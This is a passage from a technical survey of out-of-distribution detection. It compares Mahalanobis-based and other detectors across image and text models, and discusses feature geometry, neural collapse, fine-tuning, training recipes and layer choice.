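*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, revised March 2026) related these measures to detection on 22 image transformers from seven families (ViT, DeiT3, BEiTv2, MAE, EVA-02, DINOv2 and CLIP). The models differed in size, pretraining and fine-tuning. The familiar data were always ImageNet, and the OOD data came from NINCO, SSB-hard, iNaturalist, textures and OpenImages-O, a varied collection of photographs.

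The average FPR95 of the plain Mahalanobis distance ranged from 25.3% for a large ViT to 56.5% for a version of EVA-02. Classification accuracy predicted FPR95 poorly. For example, a base-size ViT with 78.5% accuracy had an FPR95 of 35.7%, while a BEiTv2 model with 85.5% accuracy had an FPR95 of 40.2%.

Janiak and colleagues then examined how much each direction contributed. They defined the separation in direction i as the average of l_i²/λ_i over OOD images minus its average over familiar images. They also recomputed FPR95 using only the K directions with the largest variances, and again using only the K with the smallest. Some models came close to their best FPR95 with a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of the spectrum. A ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k reached its best result mainly with low-variance directions, as expected from the text experiments. The pattern in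 fine-tuned RoBERTa therefore does not hold for all transformers.

Large separation also didn't guarantee good detection. A BEiTv2 model fine-tuned on ImageNet had greater separation in many directions than a version fine-tuned on ImageNet-21k, but its FPR95 was about the same or worse.

One reason is that a few images can greatly change an average. Suppose a direction contributes 1 on average for familiar images. Suppose also that it contributes 51 for one in ten OOD images, and that its contributions for the rest are distributed as they are for familiar images. The average separation is 5, which seems large, but a detector based on this direction would still accept about 86% of the OOD images.

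Separation also has to be large compared with the ordinary variation in scores. If familiar and OOD scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means 2 apart, FPR95 is 36%. Doubling the separation to 4 while tripling the standard deviation to 3 raises FPR95 to 62%.

### Local dimension times spectral slope

Janiak and colleagues next calculated rank correlations between FPR95 and the shape measures, which show whether models that rank high on one also rank high on the other. For the relative Mahalanobis distance, FPR95 correlated most strongly with the within-class spectrum. For the label-free distance, it correlated mainly with the overall covariance and the between-class scatter. The plain distance fell between the two. The product m·|s| of the local dimension and the steepness of the within-class spectrum predicted performance for all three distances, and models with a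 lower product tended to have a lower FPR95.

They explain the product as a trade-off. If familiar features spread in few directions locally, the classes must be compact for a detector to work. If the features spread in many directions, the classes can be less compact because an OOD input has more ways to deviate. They take a steep slope as a sign of compact classes, but then a lower product at a given local dimension means less compact classes, which should make detection harder. The trade-off might explain why both quantities matter, but it doesn't explain why a low product is good.

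A second explanation uses the algebra of the distance. Let δ be an input's deviation from the class mean, and let p_i be the share of its squared length that lies in direction i. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then the product of two factors:

d = ‖δ‖² · Σ_i p_i/λ_i

The first factor is the size of the deviation, and the second, called stretch, depends only on its direction. If two directions have variances of 4 and 0.25, a deviation entirely in the first has a stretch of 0.25. Moving a tenth of its squared length into the second direction raises the stretch to 0.625, 2.5 times as much. If the variances were 1.2 and 0.8, the same move would raise the stretch by only 5%. Stretch is therefore very sensitive to direction when the spectrum is steep, meaning that the variances differ widely. This could make the scores of familiar images vary more and overlap with those of OOD images.

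However, size and stretch can compensate for each other, and Janiak and colleagues found that they usually did so in part. The compensation can also be complete. If an engineer multiplies one feature by 10 for all inputs and re-estimates the covariance, squared deviations and variances in that feature both grow by a factor of 100, so the Mahalanobis distance stays the same. This holds for every invertible linear transformation of the features. Whitening, one such transformation, gives the within-class scatter a variance of 1 in every direction. This makes the slope and the product m·|s| zero but leaves every distance and the FPR95 unchanged.

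The slope alone therefore can't determine how well the Mahalanobis distance works. (Shrinkage is an exception, because it changes small variances more than large ones.) A low product may still be a useful sign that a network was trained in a way that suits the distance, but lowering the product with a linear transformation would not help.

### Scaling vectors by a power of their length

A nonlinear transformation can change the distances. Janiak and colleagues divide each vector by a power of its own length:

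φ_β(z) = z/‖z‖^β

Dividing a feature vector z by ‖z‖^β keeps its direction and changes its length to ‖z‖^(1−β). With β = 0 nothing changes, and β = 1 gives the projection onto the unit sphere used in Mahalanobis++. If two vectors have lengths 5 and 10, β = 0.5 changes their lengths to 2.24 and 3.16, so the longer one is 1.41 times as long as the shorter instead of twice as long. With β = −1 the lengths become 25 and 100, which exaggerates the difference. With β = 2 they become 0.2 and 0.1, so the order reverses. The scaling changes both the spectrum and the local dimension, and the engineer estimates the means and covariance again afterward.

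The best β varied widely between models and between OOD datasets. To choose it without OOD examples, Janiak and colleagues compute m·|s| on held-out ImageNet training images for a range of β values between −2 and 2. As β increases, the product usually rises and then falls, and they choose the β at the peak. For some models, including some ViTs, the product falls and then rises, so they choose the β at the lowest point.

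This rule is in tension with the comparison across models, where a low product was better. Janiak and colleagues note that a correlation between models doesn't necessarily identify the best setting within one model. That is true, but it means the product isn't a general measure of how suitable a shape is, and the rule is supported mainly by its performance.

The table shows FPR95 averaged over the five OOD datasets. The first column covers 12 models, all trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, and the second covers a larger set of 21.

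| Score | 12 models | 21 models |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 52.7% | 51.6% |
| Maximum logit | 53.0% | 49.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 40.1% | 42.3% |
| ViM | 38.2% | 37.7% |
| Mahalanobis (β = 0) | 37.2% | 40.4% |
| Mahalanobis++ (β = 1) | 36.0% | 37.6% |
| Mahalanobis, chosen β | 35.3% | 37.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis (β = 0) | 37.2% | 38.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis (β = 1) | 36.1% | 37.5% |
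| Relative Mahalanobis, chosen β | 35.8% | 37.3% |

Choosing β improved on Mahalanobis++ by 0.7 percentage points on the 12 models and 0.4 on the 21. For the plain distance, the chosen β beat both fixed settings on 10 of the 21 models, matched the better one on 4 and did worse on 7. The biggest gain was 4 points, on a base-size EVA-02 model, and the biggest loss was 3.2 points, on a large one. On average, controlling vector length at all therefore helps more than choosing the exact power.

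A rule of this kind uses only familiar data, so it gives one β per model. It can't find the best β in every case, because that depends on which OOD inputs arrive. Distance isn't always the best choice. On the BEiTv2 model fine-tuned on ImageNet-21k, the maximum logit had an FPR95 of 25.8%, compared with 29.8% for the best Mahalanobis score.

### Neural collapse and the choice of score

The spectrum and local dimension describe the features alone. Neural collapse also concerns the classifier that uses them. As training continues after the classifier already fits its training data, four things tend to happen:

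1. The feature vectors of each class shrink towards the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths and the widest possible equal angles. With C classes, the cosine between any two means approaches −1/(C−1), which gives angles of 120 degrees for three classes and almost 90 degrees for 150.
3. The classifier's weight vector for each class, which it multiplies with the features to get the logit, comes to point in the same direction as the class mean.
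4. The classifier comes to choose the class with the nearest mean.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) examines whether collapse explains which detector works best. It compares VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, with a pretrained vision transformer that was fine-tuned. The familiar data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes.

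The OOD datasets were sorted into near, mid and far groups by their distance from the familiar data in CLIP's feature space. A dataset's group therefore depends on both CLIP and the familiar data. House numbers, for example, counted as mid for the CIFAR datasets but far for TinyImageNet.

They measured the area under two risk-coverage curves instead of FPR95. A risk-coverage curve shows how the risk of accepting a failure changes as the detector accepts a larger share of inputs. In one curve, risk is the share of accepted inputs that are failures, and in the other it is the share of all inputs that are accepted failures. Accepted OOD images count as failures. For OOD detection, they left out familiar images that the classifier got wrong, so that flagging ordinary mistakes would not improve a score's results.

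They then ranked the scores within each combination of OOD dataset, training method, familiar dataset and metric. They used a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differed by more than chance, then compared each pair of scores with Conover's test, using Holm's correction for the large number of comparisons. They grouped scores so that no two in a group differed significantly, and reported the leading group for each setting. Scores in the same group aren't necessarily equally good, since the data may be too limited to separate them. The combinations are also not independent, because both metrics come from the same predictions, which can make differences look more certain than they are.

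| Score | What it measures | Where it was among the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax, GEN | Confidence of the class probabilities (GEN is a form of entropy) | Misclassified familiar images, both networks |
| Energy, maximum logit | Size of the logits | VGG-13: near |
| NNGuide | Energy multiplied by similarity to confident nearest neighbours | VGG-13: near, mid and far |
| fDBD | Average distance to the decision boundaries, relative to the distance from the overall mean | VGG-13: mid and far |
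| CTM | Largest cosine between the feature vector and a class's weight vector | VGG-13: mid and far, especially TinyImageNet |
| GradNorm | Size of the feature vector multiplied by how uneven the class probabilities are | ViT: near, mid and far |
| Kernel PCA error | Residual outside a curved subspace, after division by length | ViT: near, mid and far |

ViM was also strong on the ViT for near and far OOD images, but not for mid-OOD images. The study's summary of the leading scores does not include the Mahalanobis distance for either network. The results with GradNorm and kernel PCA often depended on an additional step that projects the features onto the main directions of the training data or of the predicted class.

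Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the difference between the networks to the degree of collapse. If each class shrinks to a point and the weight vectors align with the class means, a familiar image has a cosine of almost 1 with its class. An OOD image that falls in the gaps between classes has a lower cosine, so CTM can separate the two. On CIFAR-100, where VGG-13's weights and means were less well aligned, the distance to the decision boundary did better than CTM.

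In their measurements, the networks differed most in how well the classifier weights aligned with the class means, on a scale from 0 (perfect alignment) to 2 (none). On CIFAR-10, VGG-13 scored 0.03 and the ViT 1.27. Within-class scatter relative to between-class scatter differed much less, at 0.008 and 0.012. On TinyImageNet both gaps were large (0.03 against 1.13 for alignment, and 0.002 against 0.037 for scatter). So on CIFAR-10 the ViT's classes had shrunk almost as much as VGG-13's, but its classifier relied on directions other than those of the class means. This could explain why scores that compare features with the weight vectors did poorly there.

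The comparison can't show that transformers collapse less than convolutional networks, because the two networks also differed in pretraining. In the text experiments, the fine-tuned transformer had tighter, more evenly spaced clusters.

### From correlation to cause

The evidence for most of these shape measures is correlational and comes from few independent cases. Of the 22 transformers that Janiak and colleagues studied, six are versions of EVA-02 and five are closely related ViTs. They define ten spectral measures for each of three matrices, plus two measures of dimension. These 32 measures form 496 pairs, so some product of two measures could match the ranking of 22 models by chance. The familiar data were ImageNet throughout, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used only two architectures and small photographs. Pretraining may also affect both feature shape and detection quality, which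 would make them correlate even if neither influenced the other.

A more basic limit is that all these measures describe only familiar inputs. Two networks could give the familiar data the same shape while one maps OOD images into the gaps between classes and the other maps them into the middle of a class. One result suggests this matters in practice. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier projected VGG-13's features onto the main directions of the training data, NNGuide and a version of CTM based on class means got better at detecting mid OOD images. Most collapse measures barely changed, and on CIFAR-100 the relative within-class scatter even rose from 0.008 to 0.026. They conclude that the improvement came from where the projection moved the OOD images.

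Showing that a property of the feature space affects detection requires changing that property and measuring whether detection changes. Janiak and colleagues changed the spectrum and the directions of the deviations directly, and the variation in stretch responded as the formula implies, but they do not report how FPR95 changed. They also tested whether local dimension, slope and the curvature of the spectrum together predict how much familiar scores vary as β changes. The median rank correlation was only 0.54, even though they fitted the combination separately to each model.

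Vector length has better causal evidence, because detection changed when Müller and Hein rescaled the vectors of OOD images. Radial scaling is also an intervention, because it changes the geometry without changing the network or the images. But it changes the lengths, the slope and the local dimension together, so its benefit can't be credited to the slope or the local dimension.

To test collapse directly, researchers could train several copies of one network on the same data, with an extra term in the training objective that makes classes more or less compact. They would keep classification accuracy about equal and compare FPR95 on the same OOD images. For local dimension and slope, they could fix the prediction in advance and test it on new model families and on familiar data other than ImageNet. If the product of the two still ranked the models correctly, it would be useful for choosing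 a backbone, even without a proven cause.

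## How pretraining, fine-tuning and model size change the features

An engineer who builds a detector on a pretrained backbone must decide whether to fine-tune the backbone first. Fine-tuning usually requires labelled examples and produces a separate copy of the model for each task. If frozen features are good enough, the engineer avoids both.

Researchers disagree about whether frozen features are good enough for near-OOD inputs. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) argued for fine-tuning all the weights of a large vision transformer with class labels. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) report that the frozen features of newer models do almost as well without labels.

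### The case for fine-tuning

Fort and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The test is difficult because both datasets contain small photographs of similar things. Vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k reached an AUROC of 96%, compared with 85% for the best earlier method.

That improvement combines the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues' results separate the two. On the same pair of datasets, fine-tuning a pretrained vision transformer raised the AUROC of the plain Mahalanobis distance from 67.2% to 94.4%.

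This is probably because near-OOD images differ from familiar ones only in details. A dog from CIFAR-10 looks much like a wolf from CIFAR-100, so a detector needs features that distinguish one kind of animal from another. Training the network to tell wolves from foxes strengthens these features.

The pretraining dataset, ImageNet-21k, includes dogs, ships and aeroplanes, so the backbone had already been trained on many of the kinds of object used as out-of-distribution inputs in the test. The result may not hold for objects that are also missing from the pretraining data.

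Fort and colleagues also gave the detector a few known OOD examples. AUROC rose to 98.7% with one image per OOD class and to 99.46% with ten. The OOD test images came from the same classes as the examples, so these figures don't show how well the detector would recognise other kinds of OOD image.

### What fine-tuning removes

Fine-tuning can also make detection much worse. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests RoBERTa on eight pairs of text datasets. Four pairs involve a covariate shift, which the paper calls a non-semantic shift. For example, the familiar data are single sentences from film reviews and the OOD data are full reviews from IMDB, but both sets have the same two classes, positive and negative. The other four involve a semantic shift, because the OOD data are news topics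 or types of request that the researchers left out of the training data. The table shows average FPR95.

| Features and score | Covariate shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, Mahalanobis | 29.9% | 70.7% |
| Fine-tuned, Mahalanobis | 81.0% | 33.9% |
| Frozen, nearest neighbours | 28.7% | 63.9% |
| Fine-tuned, nearest neighbours | 81.0% | 32.8% |
| Fine-tuned with an extra loss that keeps classes apart, Mahalanobis | 51.7% | 37.6% |
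| GNOME (frozen and fine-tuned combined) | 36.9% | 36.1% |

Fine-tuning roughly halved FPR95 for semantic shift but more than doubled it for covariate shift. The most extreme case was the film reviews, where FPR95 with the Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.01% to 91.3%.

Length can explain the good result before fine-tuning. The single sentences have 19 tokens on average and the IMDB reviews have 230, so features that reflect length separate them easily. But length doesn't help decide whether a review is positive, so fine-tuning doesn't train the network to preserve it.

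To check this, Chen and colleagues trained two probes, small classifiers that take a network's features as input. One predicted sentence length, and the other predicted whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. As fine-tuning went on, both probes became less accurate and the AUROC for IMDB reviews fell, while the model got better at its task.

Many things change during fine-tuning, so this correlation is weak evidence of a cause. Chen and colleagues ran a more direct test by limiting how much fine-tuning disturbs the pretrained features. When they trained only the final classifier at first and the whole network afterwards, FPR95 fell from 81.0% to 60.3% for covariate shift but rose from 33.9% to 41.6% for semantic shift. Two milder methods reduced FPR95 for covariate shift by only 3 to 5 percentage points, but did not harm the detection of semantic shift.

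Both results follow if fine-tuning removes features that don't distinguish the classes, as Ren and colleagues suggested. Removing them makes a semantic shift easier to detect, because they are mostly noise for that purpose, but it makes a covariate shift harder to detect, because they contain the evidence of it. Suppose a length feature has a standard deviation of 1 among familiar texts, and a long review lies 10 from their mean. The feature adds 100 to the review's squared Mahalanobis distance. If fine-tuning makes the feature independent of length, the feature adds only about 1, as it does for a familiar text.

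This effect requires the network to lose information about length, and the probes suggest that it lost some. Shrinking the feature would not be enough, because rescaling leaves the Mahalanobis distance unchanged.

The CIFAR test is also a semantic shift, so Chen and colleagues' results agree with those of Fort and colleagues. The two studies tested different sets of shifts.

However, frozen features did not reliably detect every covariate shift. On two datasets of toxic comments, one from Twitter and one from Wikipedia, the Mahalanobis distance on frozen features had an FPR95 of 44.4% or 73.7%, depending on which dataset was in-distribution. An engineer may also not want to flag a long film review that the model can still classify. Chen and colleagues argue that flagging is the cautious choice where errors have serious consequences, because accuracy tends to drop considerably on such inputs.

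Since nobody knows in advance which kind of shift will occur, they propose a score called GNOME that uses both sets of features. It measures the Mahalanobis distance in each feature space, standardises the two distances and averages them:

GNOME(x) = ½ · [(d_pre(x) − μ_pre)/σ_pre + (d_ft(x) − μ_ft)/σ_ft]

Here d_pre and d_ft are the distances in the frozen and fine-tuned feature spaces, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each distance on held-out familiar texts. Without this standardization, the feature space with the larger distances would dominate the average.

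GNOME had an average FPR95 of 36.5% over the eight pairs, compared with 44.6% for the best earlier method. It runs two networks, but that doesn't by itself explain the gain, because averaging the distances from two fine-tuned models gave 56.1%. GNOME was slightly worse than the best single method on each kind of shift. This is expected, because averaging makes an input that is unusual in only one feature space look less unusual.

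### Frozen features from larger models

RoBERTa is small by current standards, and newer backbones might keep both kinds of information in a more accessible form. Barkley and colleagues tested this on 59 pairings of a frozen backbone with a detection task, 51 with images and 8 with text. They compared the label-free Mahalanobis distance with ReSCOPED, which also needs no class labels and examines the density of the familiar data near the new vector.

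ReSCOPED requires a small diffusion model with about 8 million parameters, which the engineer trains on the feature vectors of familiar inputs. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from its training examples. To do so, it has to learn the gradient of the log-density, s(z) = ∇ log p(z), which points from a vector z towards places where familiar vectors are more common. The detector computes

T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z), where κ(z) = −Tr(∇s(z)).

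The numerator measures how steeply the log-density rises at z. The denominator measures the log-density's curvature, which is large if the density has a narrow peak. Under mild conditions, the two have the same average over the familiar data.

For example, if the n features are uncorrelated Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, then s(z) = −z and κ(z) = n, so T = ‖z‖²/n. Familiar vectors have lengths close to √n, so their T is about 1. A vector of length 2√n has T = 4. A vector at the mean has T = 0, because the density peaks there and so its gradient is zero.

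The Mahalanobis distance would accept the vector at the mean, although almost no familiar vector lies near that point when n is large. ReSCOPED estimates how common each value of T is among familiar inputs and treats rare values as suspect, whether high or low, so it flags this vector. Real features aren't Gaussian, so their usual value of T need not be 1. The method only needs T to be consistent for familiar inputs and different for OOD inputs.

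The engineer also has to choose a noise level for the diffusion model. Too little noise makes T respond to tiny irregularities in the features, while too much blurs the structure that separates familiar from OOD inputs. Barkley and colleagues chose a level of about 0.09 on one task, with house numbers as the familiar data and celebrity portraits as the OOD data, and used it for all the other tasks.

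This task was also one of their nine small-image tests, so its result is not independent of the choice. This probably had little effect on their conclusions, because both detectors had an AUROC of at least 99.9% on that task with every backbone, and a broad range of noise levels worked well across the 59 combinations.

The image backbones included DINOv3, a family of vision transformers pretrained on unlabelled images. ReSCOPED reached an AUROC of 94.3% on the frozen large model, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. This is close to the 96% that Fort and colleagues obtained, but the backbones differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

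The next table gives AUROC for the three DINOv3 sizes on two other near-OOD tests. The first uses CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data. The second uses 200 ImageNet classes as the familiar data and averages AUROC over two OOD datasets, SSB-hard and NINCO.

| Frozen backbone | CIFAR: Mahalanobis | CIFAR: ReSCOPED | ImageNet: Mahalanobis | ImageNet: ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
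| DINOv3 small | 86.4% | 86.4% | 70.7% | 61.4% |
| DINOv3 base | 92.3% | 91.9% | 79.7% | 83.4% |
| DINOv3 large | 97.0% | 96.9% | 88.7% | 88.2% |

Both detectors improved as the models grew. On ImageNet, the gap between them shrank from 9.3 percentage points to 3.7 and then to 0.5. Their scores could still have differed at 88%, although any two detectors must converge as they approach 100%. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less with a strong backbone.

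With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the Mahalanobis distances of familiar images became more spread out in larger models, but those of OOD images increased even more. The improvement in detection therefore did not come simply from familiar features clustering more tightly.

The conclusion about detectors rests on two detectors and, for the ImageNet result, three sizes of one model family. Detectors with equal AUROC may also flag different images. Barkley and colleagues treat newer and larger backbones as better, but the results did not always improve. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the Mahalanobis distance detected house numbers slightly less well on the large DINOv3 model (98.3%) than on the small one (99.7%). The older DINOv2 did better than DINOv3 of the same base size on CIFAR-100 images (95.2% against 92.3%) but much worse on house numbers (82.9% against 99.0%).

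Barkley and colleagues did not test on medical or biological data. Their image tests also did not include cases where only the appearance changes and the labels still apply, such as scans from a new machine.

### Large language models as feature extractors

The text experiments used Qwen3, a family of language models that generate text one token at a time. Barkley and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens in an input to get one vector per input. They tested models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, along with the much smaller BERT. The familiar data were either CLINC requests or film reviews from SST. For CLINC, the OOD inputs were requests outside the known intents; for SST, they were texts from other collections. The table shows AUROC.

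| Frozen backbone | CLINC: Mahalanobis | CLINC: ReSCOPED | SST: Mahalanobis | SST: ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1% | 81.5% | 96.5% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 85.6% | 85.6% | 93.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 86.7% | 86.1% | 93.4% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 90.3% | 90.0% | 95.1% | 94.9% |

Larger models clearly helped on CLINC, where the OOD requests resemble the familiar ones. On SST, the Mahalanobis distance worked slightly better with BERT than with any Qwen3 model, and ReSCOPED improved enough to match it.

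Barkley and colleagues say that frozen Qwen3 features rival or outperform methods that use fine-tuning and class labels. However, the BERT models in their comparison, which reached at most 82.1% on CLINC, were fine-tuned without the intent labels. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with labels and reported 97.9% with the plain Mahalanobis distance. The two groups may have prepared the data differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that labels still help considerably in detecting unfamiliar intents, even when the fine-tuned model is far smaller than Qwen3.

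In earlier work too, a larger language model did not always have better features for detection. When Chen and colleagues replaced the base-size RoBERTa with the large one, the FPR95 of the frozen Mahalanobis distance rose from 29.9% to 58.7% for covariate shift and from 70.7% to 83.6% for semantic shift. However, they used the class token, and this choice can greatly affect the results. For the base-size model, averaging the token vectors of the first and last layers instead reduced FPR95 for semantic shift from 70.7% to 47.5%.

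Such a detector can screen prompts. A language model processes the whole prompt before it starts to write, so the detector can score the prompt's features at that point and refuse the request or send it to another system. For the largest Qwen3 model in the study, ReSCOPED added about 5.4 milliseconds on an NVIDIA 4090 graphics card.

Barkley and colleagues also scored one familiar request and one OOD request after every token. The scores were unstable at first, when the average covered only a few tokens. The familiar request's score then fell below the alarm threshold, while the OOD request's score stayed above it for most of the request. With only two requests, this example illustrates the method but doesn't show how well it works in general.

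### Training recipes and accuracy

Changing how a model is trained can also make it more accurate without making it larger. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) examined whether this improves detection too. They compared 56 versions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. They tested 21 post-hoc detectors on each version, using eight OOD datasets that ranged from NINCO and SSB-hard to handwritten digits and synthetic images.

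Among versions less accurate than the original recipe's 76.2%, higher accuracy went with better detection, with a rank correlation of 0.38. But many of these versions were trained on images altered to mislead them, which lowers accuracy and makes the logits less distinct, so higher accuracy may not be what improved detection. Among versions with accuracy of 76.2% or more, the correlation was −0.08.

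Such a weak correlation would mean little by itself, but some training recipes made detection much worse. Averaged over all detectors and OOD datasets, FPR95 was 42.1% for the original recipe and 62.9% for TorchVision 2, which has an accuracy of 80.9%. Even among versions with almost the same accuracy, about 80%, average FPR95 ranged from 47.5% to 69.1%.

To find out why, Krumpl and colleagues compared the features of four versions. The first used the original recipe. The second used MixUp, which blends two training images and their labels, and the third used CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. The fourth used TorchVision 2, which combines MixUp and CutMix with other changes, including label smoothing. Label smoothing trains the network to give the correct class slightly less than 100% probability.

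The feature vectors became shorter and varied less from the original training recipe through MixUp and CutMix to TorchVision 2. They also varied in fewer directions, as measured by the participation ratio (Σ_i λ_i)² / Σ_i λ_i², where λ_i is the variance in direction i. This ratio is 2 for two equal variances and about 1.1 for variances of 4 and 0.25.

Detection of iNaturalist photographs got worse in the same order. With the maximum logit, FPR95 rose from 30.6% to 57.7%, then 70.9% and 77.5%. With ReAct, a detector that caps unusually large feature values before computing the logits, it rose from 16.8% to 88.6%. ReAct relies on familiar and OOD images activating the network to different degrees, and this difference gradually changed under the newer recipes.

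The recipes must have affected familiar and OOD images differently, because shorter vectors alone can't explain the loss in detection performance. If all the features shrank by the same factor, the logits, apart from their constant terms, would shrink by that factor too, and the ranking of images would stay almost the same.

Some detectors were less sensitive to the recipe, including nearest neighbours, the relative Mahalanobis distance and GRAM. GRAM compares the correlations between features in several layers with those in the training data. Its AUROC was on average only 1.7 percentage points lower than with the original recipe.

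Krumpl and colleagues also found that the type of OOD data accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC and the particular combination of model and detector for 21%. The model alone and the detector alone each accounted for less than 10%. A ranking of detectors on the original ResNet-50 therefore does not reliably predict which one will work best on a network trained with a different recipe.

Detectors also differ in how well they separate misclassified in-distribution images from OOD images. The softmax score had an AUROC of 90.7% for correctly classified images but only 67.7% for misclassified ones, so it partly measures how difficult an image is. Nearest neighbours scored 89.1% and 84.0%, and GRAM scored 89.7% on both.

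A smaller test covered four base-size vision transformers trained only on ImageNet, each with a different recipe. They were more accurate than the convolutional networks but no better at detection. Nearest neighbours, the relative Mahalanobis distance and GRAM again worked comparatively well, while methods like ReAct got much worse.

Four models are too few to show whether detection in transformers also improves and then declines as accuracy rises. These results are compatible with the gains that Barkley and colleagues found, because DINOv3 was trained on far more images. A training recipe that raises ImageNet accuracy doesn't add the kind of general information that features gain from more images, and it may remove some.

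## Which layer and which part of the input to read

Most detectors read the features of the network's last layer, which may lack information that the model's task doesn't need. For example, if a network is trained to recognise fluid around the lungs, its last layer may contain little information about a pacemaker. Earlier layers respond more to edges, textures and colours, which change when a hospital buys a new scanner or stains tissue differently. But these details also vary a lot between ordinary images, which can hide an anomaly. The best layer to read may therefore depend on the type of anomaly.

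### Several detectors at different depths

In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) tested different layers of two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG16, on chest X-rays from CheXpert. After every operation in the network, they averaged each feature map over the image to get one vector and computed its Mahalanobis distance from the training data.

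They first trained ResNet18 to tell an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung, then added a grey square or a white ring at a random position in held-out X-rays. The squares were easier to detect from earlier layers, and AUROC for the ring peaked at a different depth. Detection from the last hidden layer was comparatively poor.

They then tested two real differences. In one test, the networks learned to recognise fluid around the lungs from X-rays without support devices, and the OOD images showed pacemakers. In the other, the training images came only from men and the OOD images from women. The table shows AUROC.

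| Where the distance comes from | Pacemaker: ResNet18 | Pacemaker: VGG16 | Unseen sex: ResNet18 | Unseen sex: VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 57.1% | 55.8% | 55.6% | 55.2% |
| Sum over layers | 64.5% | 66.0% | 64.3% | 63.0% |
| Same sum without the last hidden layer | 71.4% | 67.4% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Best single layer | 75.1% | 76.4% | 72.2% | 76.3% |
| Best of four branches | 76.2% | 76.2% | 71.8% | 76.4% |

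The last two rows are upper bounds, because finding the best layer or branch requires OOD images. In ResNet18, the best layer for detecting pacemakers came after the 51st operation, and the best for detecting the unseen sex came after the 44th. Neither was among the earliest layers, so the evidence was still detectable through much of the network and became hard to detect at the end.

Lee and colleagues combined layers in one weighted sum. Anthony and Kamnitsas found that the weights that best detected the square made the ring harder to detect, and vice versa. So they divided each network into four branches, at the points where it reduces the image's resolution. Within each branch, they standardised each layer's distance using its mean and standard deviation on the training images, then added the results. Each branch has its own threshold, and the system flags an image if its total exceeds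 the threshold in any branch.

On ResNet18, this reached a balanced accuracy of 71.4% for pacemakers and unseen sex together, versus 68.1% for a weighted sum with optimised weights. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of familiar images accepted and the share of OOD images flagged. Anthony and Kamnitsas chose the thresholds by searching on the same OOD tasks, so they present this result as an upper bound too.

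Using several detectors together also produces more false alarms. If four detectors each accept 95% of familiar images and their errors are independent, all four accept only 81%. For all four to accept 95%, each would have to accept about 98.7%, and would then miss more OOD images.

These results are a precedent for transformers, but the remedy doesn't carry over directly because a standard vision transformer has no reductions in resolution at which to divide it. *TrustMix* (2026) reports that intermediate features improve the Mahalanobis distance in deeper networks. For a base-size vision transformer, it uses the features from all 12 layers.

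### Layer choice in vision-language models

Vision-language models such as CLIP allow a different score at each layer. Maximum concept matching, or MCM, compares an image's vector v with the vectors t_1, …, t_M of sentences that describe the familiar data:

MCM(x) = max_j exp(cos(v, t_j)/τ) / Σ_m exp(cos(v, t_m)/τ)

This score is the maximum softmax probability with cosine similarities in place of logits, so it again depends only on the differences between them. An image with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to every sentence gets the same score as one with 0.1 to every sentence, although the first image fits the descriptions better.

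To apply the score to an earlier layer, researchers pass that layer's features through the projection the model learned for its last layer. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) did this with ImageNet as the familiar data and found that the last layer was usually the best single layer. This method may put earlier layers at a disadvantage because the projection was not trained for them.

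Averaging the scores of several layers helped more. For CLIP with a base-size vision transformer, average FPR95 fell from 42.3% to 30.7%. It stayed at about 37% for a large CLIP model and barely changed for vision transformers trained with class labels. The best set of layers also depended on the familiar dataset.

Meza De la Jara and colleagues choose the layers using only familiar images. For each candidate set of layers, they sort the images' average scores into the bins of a histogram and compute the entropy H = −Σ_b p_b log p_b, where p_b is the share of scores in bin b. H is 0 when all scores fall in one bin and about 1.39 when they are spread evenly over four. They choose the set with the lowest entropy because they assume that OOD images stand out more clearly when familiar scores are concentrated.

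*Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues, 2026) compares layers on medical images from Gutbrod and colleagues' benchmarks. It uses UniMedCLIP and BioMedCLIP, two medical vision-language models with base-size vision transformers. In the tissue test, near-OOD images show other cancers or species, or come from other scanners. In the brain test, the familiar images are MRI scans and the near-OOD images are CT scans. With UniMedCLIP, an early layer worked best on tissue and a middle layer worked best on brain scans.

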